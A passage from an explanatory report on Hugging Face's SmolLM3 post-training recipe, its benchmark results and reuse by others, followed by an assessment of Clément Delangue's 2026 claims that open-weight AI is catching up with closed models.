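The loss starts at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. It can approach its minimum of −1 only if the chosen answer becomes much more probable than it was and the rejected one much less probable.

Zephyr's training log ends with average log-ratios of about −45 for chosen answers and −83 for rejected ones. With β = 0.1, these are rewards of −4.5 and −8.3. A pair with these values has a DPO loss of 0.02, close to the minimum of 0. Its APO-zero loss is −0.01, hardly better than the starting value of 0, because the chosen answer has become much less probable.

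APO-zero makes sense only if the chosen answers are better than what the model would write itself. Otherwise, raising their probability could make the model worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues offer another version, APO-down, for that case. Qwen3-32B is more than ten times the size of SmolLM3, so APO-zero was a reasonable choice.

But Hugging Face did not adopt the other half of the paper's method. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got their best results from pairs in which a stronger model had lightly edited the weaker answer, so that the two differed mainly in quality. Answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B can also differ in length, style and many other respects, and the training signal doesn't separate these differences from quality.

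Even so, the pairs helped in an early test on instruction-following prompts, where APO-zero added 15 to 20 points on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Hugging Face also found that scores were fairly stable from 2,000 to 340,000 pairs, with some decline in thinking mode beyond 100,000. The final run used 169,000 pairs, probably more than it needed.

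### The model merge

By this point SmolLM3 had become worse at handling long documents. Hugging Face traced the decline to the reasoning round of mid-training. The preference data did not help either, since it was limited to 24,000 tokens per example.

The team repaired the damage without further training. It first averaged the weights of several APO checkpoints, which researchers call a model soup. It then mixed the soup with an earlier checkpoint that was good at long documents:

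merged weight = 0.9 × soup weight + 0.1 × earlier weight

If a weight was 0.50 in the soup and 0.30 in the earlier checkpoint, it became 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.48. This can work because both models descend from the same base model, so each weight plays a similar role in both. The merged model recovered the base model's score on RULER, a long-document benchmark, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The proportions 0.9 and 0.1 were chosen because they scored best.

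### How good the model was

The scores below come from the model card, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*. Global MMLU is a set of general-knowledge questions in many languages.

| Benchmark (%) | SmolLM3, direct | SmolLM3, thinking | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | Qwen3-4B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 30.7 | 58.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 15.2 | 30.0 | 34.4 | 52.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 55.3 |
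| IFEval | 76.7 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| Global MMLU | 53.5 | 64.1 | 62.3 | 73.3 |

Thinking raised SmolLM3's average on AIME 2025 from about 3 problems out of 30 to 11 and doubled its score on LiveCodeBench. But it made the model worse at following instructions and calling software tools.

Hugging Face describes SmolLM3 as competitive with 4-billion-parameter models, while acknowledging that Qwen3-4B "generally achieves the highest scores". That description is too generous in thinking mode, where Qwen3-4B outscored SmolLM3 on all eight tests on the model card, including by 22 points on AIME 2025. Qwen3-1.7B, with little more than half of SmolLM3's parameters, beat it on three of the eight. Hugging Face's claim that SmolLM3 leads models of its own size is better supported. In direct mode, it beat Qwen2.5-3B, an older Alibaba model, on five of the seven tests they shared.

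In direct mode, SmolLM3 beat Qwen3-4B on only one test, IFEval, by 76.7 to 68.9. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), a study by outside researchers, notes that SmolLM3's post-training data includes instructions based on IFEval's own rules, and synthetic questions derived from the training set of GSM8K. The model wasn't necessarily trained on the IFEval test itself, but training on the same kinds of instruction probably makes its score overstate its ability slightly. Outsiders can check for this overlap because the post-training data is published, which they could not do from the weights alone.

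### Reinforcement learning, after the release

Hugging Face skipped reinforcement learning for SmolLM3, mostly for lack of time. It later tried GRPO on the direct mode, which is meant for short answers, using mathematics problems with verified answers. Rewards and test scores went up, but the responses got much longer. The model had started to reason at length, even writing "Wait" before rechecking its work, because the reward counted correct answers and long reasoning helped produce them.

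The team then penalized long answers. The penalty was 0 up to a threshold and grew steadily to −1 at a maximum length. For example, if the threshold were 2,500 tokens and the maximum 3,000, an answer of 2,750 tokens would lose half a point. With penalties set at around 2,500 to 3,000 tokens, GRPO nearly doubled the direct mode's AIME 2025 score compared with APO while keeping answers reasonably short.

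Training both modes together was unstable because each needed its own length penalty, and the team had not solved this when it published the Playbook. Open-R1 had similar trouble with GRPO. Both projects produced useful gains in mathematics but no finished general model.

The Playbook recommends reinforcement learning mainly for models with 20 billion parameters or more. For smaller models, Hugging Face prefers on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates its own answers and a stronger teacher model grades them. It cites the Qwen3 team's results, in which this method scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 chip-hours, while reinforcement learning scored 67.6% after 17,920. If that pattern holds, developers of small open models have a strong reason to keep relying on larger models as teachers.

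### What the recipe gave to others

When Hugging Face launched SmolLM3, it had not released the mid-training and post-training data, but it promised to publish both along with the training scripts, and it largely did. According to Ecosyste.ms, Hugging Face added the full post-training recipe to the Alignment Handbook on July 24, 2025, 16 days after the model came out. The post-training data is public as SmolTalk2 (8.6 million rows), and Hugging Face also lists the model's intermediate checkpoints and settings. The European Open Source AI Index's *SmolLM* entry, updated in March 2026, lists the data, weights and code as available for both the base and final models, but no peer-reviewed paper.

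A few parts of the recipe are hard to find. In *short sft config*, zhengwenzhen asked for the data behind the long-document model used in the merge, because the published recipe did not seem to include it. In another Hugging Face discussion, a user could not find two of the code datasets named in the pre-training settings. Someone could probably use the recipe to train a very similar model, but not an exact copy.

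Other researchers mostly reuse parts of the recipe. *Search From the Start* (2026), a paper on training models to use search from the beginning, takes 52,806 conversations from SmolTalk and SmolTalk2 for one of its fine-tuning datasets. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana et al., 2026) uses the SmolTalk2 SFT mixture and SmolLM3's chat format to test a way of training models over ordinary internet connections. These researchers needed data they could inspect and a format known to work, so SmolLM3 did not have to be the best small model.

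The recipe also has a legal use. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) follows the European Union AI Office's template for describing training data, and the company offers the summary as an example for other open models trained only on public datasets.

The record of failures may be just as useful. Nobody could have learned about the duplicated random seed or the missing system messages from the weights alone, and another team could easily have repeated both mistakes.

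### Small models in late 2026

Developers are now using similar data and methods to train much smaller models. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a model with a tenth of SmolLM3's parameters that is meant to run on users' own devices. Its SFT data has 1.83 billion tokens, about as many as SmolLM3's, and comes largely from open datasets. The developers followed SFT with on-policy distillation from several teacher models, the approach Hugging Face had favored for small models. They then trained the model to tolerate less precise weights, which take up less memory.

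Hugging Face warned in the Playbook that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters are usually much worse assistants than larger ones. There is still demand for them. The team's page shows about three times as many downloads for the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 chat model as for SmolLM3.

Hugging Face also has newer competition in fully open small models. On November 30, 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training code, evaluations and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 built them so that researchers with modest computing budgets could study how language models learn.

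## What Hugging Face's leaders claim about open AI catching up, and how the claims have fared

Hugging Face's own models are too small to compete with the best closed ones, so its claims that open AI is catching up are about other developers' models. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, made four such claims in 2026:

- In May he said that comparing an open-weight model with a closed service was like comparing an engine with a car.
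- In the same interview he argued that slowing down open AI would leave the technology in the hands of one, two or three companies.
- In July he claimed that sharing research makes training about ten times more efficient.
- In August he said that Chinese developers, who already led in open models, might soon dominate the frontier, meaning the most capable models of any kind.

### The race to the frontier

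Delangue told CNBC on August 3 that he "wouldn't be surprised" if Chinese developers "start dominating at the frontier" by the end of 2026 or in 2027, according to Quartz. His reason was that Chinese developers share what they learn, while American ones are "building in silos". The forecast is hedged, and it is about China rather than open models, so Chinese developers could fulfil it with closed ones.

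He was right that China leads in open models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, the largest share of any country, according to *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026). The three highest-scoring open-weight models in mid-November were also Chinese, according to *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 33 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 32. But an American model, Inkling 2 Small, was only a point behind GLM-5.3, so much of China's lead comes from Kimi.

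Closed models led the overall ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, also from mid-November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the first three places at different settings, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth.

These rankings use the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score (Raschka, 2026). Raschka warns that a score can change between versions of the index because the tests change.

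The gap between the best open-weight and closed models changed a lot in 2026. On June 16, the best open-weight models scored 44 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In July, Artificial Analysis reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, which cut the gap from 16 points to 3. By September the gap was 9 points, with the best closed models at 53 and the best open-weight models at 44, according to results reproduced by The Code.

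New closed models caused part of that September increase, but the tests had changed too. Pairs of models that Artificial Analysis scored before and after a revision show the effect of such changes. The April scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

| Open-weight and closed model | Before the revision | Gap | After the revision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
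| Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 | 54 and 60 (April) | 6 | 43 and 55 (June) | 12 |
| Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 | 57 and 60 (July) | 3 | 44 and 50 (September) | 6 |

The gap doubled both times. Harder tests tend to spread strong models further apart, so the doubling could be a harmless effect of the new scale. It could also mean that open developers had tuned their models to the familiar tests.

The research institute Epoch AI measures the gap in months, by combining many benchmarks into one index and comparing when open and closed models reached the same level. In October 2025 it estimated the average lag at about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*. For January to May 2026 it found a lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, which it likens to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By this measure, the gap was not shrinking in May, when Delangue said it was.

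In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) made a similar comparison using the Intelligence Index. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Such a lag can look small even when the newest closed model is far ahead. GLM-5.2 scored 51 at the time, 9 points below Claude Fable 5.

In mid-2026, *Prediction* (2026), a post on Doubleword's company blog, extrapolated the shrinking lag between open and closed models to reach zero around December 3, 2026. That date has passed, and the leading models are still closed.

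The lag is longer in some areas. In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. A British government institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On an Epoch test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months.

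Delangue's forecast has another year to run. But open-weight models have so far trailed the frontier by several months, and Chinese developers have less than four weeks left to dominate it in 2026.

### How open the leading models are

Delangue credits China's progress to openness, but the Chinese models nearest the frontier are not fully open. Artificial Analysis also scores models' openness from 0 to 100, based on up to 6 points for access to the model and 12 for disclosure of its data, methods and code. A developer that releases its weights, code and methods without restrictions but keeps its data secret can get at most 12 of the 18 points, a score of 67. Fourteen models share the top score of 89, including Ai2's Olmo 3.1 and the Swiss model Apertus. No Kimi or GLM model is among the top 15.

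Z.ai shares some of its training process. It published slime, the reinforcement learning software it used for GLM-5, and disclosed that it pre-trained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Other developers can use the software, but they can't learn from a token count which documents to collect.

The fully open models are much weaker. All the scores below use the same version of the Intelligence Index.

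| Model | Parameters | What the developer shares | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | weights | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | weights, reinforcement learning software | 32 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | weights | 20 |
| K2 Horizon | 375 billion | weights, with data and code promised | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | weights, code and much of the data | 14 |
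| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 32 billion | weights, data and code | no current score |

In September the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Horizon as part of the world's largest family of fully open models, each released with its training data and code. But the model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, says the data and code "will be released". The promise is credible because the university's earlier K2 models are among those with the top openness score.

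According to the card, K2 Horizon also matches or beats open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size on agent benchmarks. It compares less favorably on the Intelligence Index. GLM-5.3, which is twice as large, scored 14 points higher, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored slightly higher with a fourteenth of the parameters.

Nobody but their developers can fully reproduce the open models that are close to the frontier. Recipes published by Hugging Face and Ai2 have helped other researchers train small models, but no fully open project has produced a model nearly as capable as Kimi.

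### Lambert's case that open models will not keep up

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the Zephyr paper, expects American closed laboratories to pull clearly ahead. He explains why in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He says he is somewhat surprised that this hasn't happened already, since closed laboratories have much more computing power for training and research. But he expects open developers to keep pace on well-established benchmarks.

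But he thinks closed models are more robust in ways that benchmarks miss. This matters most to people who constantly bring a model new kinds of problems, such as office workers who use it as an assistant. He expects open models to do better in repetitive automation, where a business runs the same task many times and can adapt a cheap model to it.

His most important technical argument is that developers whose models run on other people's computers get much less feedback from users. Reinforcement learning now depends more on realistic tasks, and the companies behind coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex can watch people use them for real work. They may be able to train directly on that feedback.

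Lambert also thinks the race will depend on money, because only real revenue will keep attracting investment. He expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble first, perhaps in late 2026, and their models to show the effect three to nine months later. It is too early to judge that forecast.

The best reply is *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that no technical advance stays secret for long, so when a closed laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, others work out how it did so and catch up. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and compares models within each on benchmarks from that era, with the best result set to 100.

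In the first era, Meta's Llama 2 started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. The reasoning era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. The first strong open rival, DeepSeek's R1, was only 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 caught up 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the current agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

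Three eras are too few to show much of a trend, and 6 months is still well over half of 8.5. The method also measures only the time until an open model passes the first closed model of its era, and by then the closed laboratories have released better ones. Still, the result is good evidence against a steadily widening gap.

It is weaker evidence against Lambert's view that open models won't keep up in every area. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, yet the firm still prefers Fable for daily work. It says Anthropic has built better products around its model and developers can easily train for public benchmarks. The longer lag in cybersecurity also fits Lambert's view.

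### Whether sharing makes training ten times more efficient

Delangue bases his tenfold figure on the idea that secretive laboratories waste computing by repeating one another's experiments and mistakes. Hugging Face's own records suggest a smaller saving. SmolLM3's main run took about 63% of the project's chip-hours. A second team that had the finished recipe and could skip everything else would save the other 37%, making it about 1.6 times as efficient.

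Larger laboratories may use a bigger share of their computing for experiments. But a recipe could make training ten times more efficient only if it made 90% of the computing unnecessary. Recipes also leave a lot of work to do. DeepSeek had described how it trained R1-Zero, but Hugging Face didn't finish its attempt to repeat the result in Open-R1.

Sharing finished models saves far more. Zephyr needed at most 64 chip-hours for a typical training run because Mistral had already done the pre-training. Distillation achieved an almost exactly tenfold saving over reinforcement learning in the Qwen team's result that Hugging Face cites in its Playbook, but it required a stronger teacher model. Delangue's figure is therefore plausible for developers who build on someone else's strong model but doubtful for those who start from scratch.

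### The engine and the car

When a Turing Post interviewer asked about Lambert's doubts, Delangue said that comparing a bare open-weight model with a closed service is like saying, "My engine is never going to be better than the car." Customers of a closed service send requests through an API, an interface for software. Behind it, Delangue said, there may be tools, several models and a harness, the software that lets a model carry out tasks as an agent.

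Two examples support his point. The Claude Fable 5 score that led the Intelligence Index in June included a fallback to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests but gave users a worse experience because Anthropic's harness was better.

But the system around the model doesn't explain the whole gap. Opus 4.8 scored only 56 on its own, so it is unlikely to be why Fable reached 60. Testers can also run every model in the same harness, as Artificial Analysis does in some of its agent tests.

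Delangue argued more broadly that open models don't need to be equally accurate. A model on the user's own computer is private and almost free to run, and its owner can retrain it for a particular job. This is true of small models, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Qwen3.8 27B would fit on one chip, but it scored 20 to Kimi's 46. Users therefore have to choose between the convenience of a local model and performance close to the frontier. The choice may get easier, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

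Delangue estimated that 99% of AI work still went to large proprietary models, and hoped that specialized and local models would eventually handle 95%. His 99% figure was probably too high. By August, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

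### Concentrated power

Delangue told Turing Post that without open models, datasets and software, nobody could compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and the big technology companies. He argued that those few companies would capture the profits and wouldn't create enough jobs to replace the ones that AI destroys. This argument about power doesn't depend on open models taking the lead. He also said that American leadership in AI came from openness, since ChatGPT used the transformer design that Google had published.

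He makes a similar argument about security, saying that restricting a powerful model to a few organizations leaves most defenders without it, and that the model may leak anyway. He raised the point about defenders' access to models at the United Nations in September 2026. According to Stan, he had said in August that closed services can fail defenders because guardrails against misuse can also block legitimate security work.

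Lambert partly agrees with him about power. He expects governments and other institutions to support open models as they realize that only one or a few companies could end up with very powerful AI. He also thinks bans on open models are impossible to enforce, because another country could train and release similar ones.

The evidence is less favorable to Delangue's claim that open-source projects fix security flaws much faster than proprietary ones. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users, so attackers could use an open model to exploit the flaws in the interval. Semafor notes that users can also remove an open model's guardrails. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months in cybersecurity, defenders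 with access to closed models have that long to prepare, which is an argument for releasing the most dangerous capabilities in stages.

Open weights also spread power less widely than Delangue suggests, since only a few companies can afford to train a model like Kimi. Users can keep the models already released, but they can't make those companies release future models.

### Hugging Face's stake and the sale to Nvidia

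Delangue told Turing Post that companies are free to keep their models closed for business reasons but should say so honestly instead of citing safety. His own position has a business reason too. Hugging Face gives away most of its services and charges for some, including enterprise accounts, storage and robots. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million, according to the July podcast page *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). The $12.93 billion that Nvidia agreed in September to pay is up to about 130 times that revenue, which makes sense only if the use of open AI keeps growing.

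Delangue approached Nvidia, according to Huang. Nvidia sells the chips that many open models run on and is also the largest contributor of models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models. It would therefore own the site where its competitors publish their models.

Huang also promised that users could still choose their own cloud providers. His announcement doesn't mention any outside body that would hold Nvidia to these promises of openness. Stan reports that the US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals, alongside a years-long investigation of the company's conduct.

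Huang left his post as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. Delangue responded that Hugging Face would "keep fighting for open-source AI, harder than ever", according to Goodtech's *Départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia's board soon reinstated Huang, who returned on December 1. EconoTimes reported on December 4 that Delangue says the upheaval has not stopped the sale. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion would go toward retaining employees. The deal still needs regulatory clearance.
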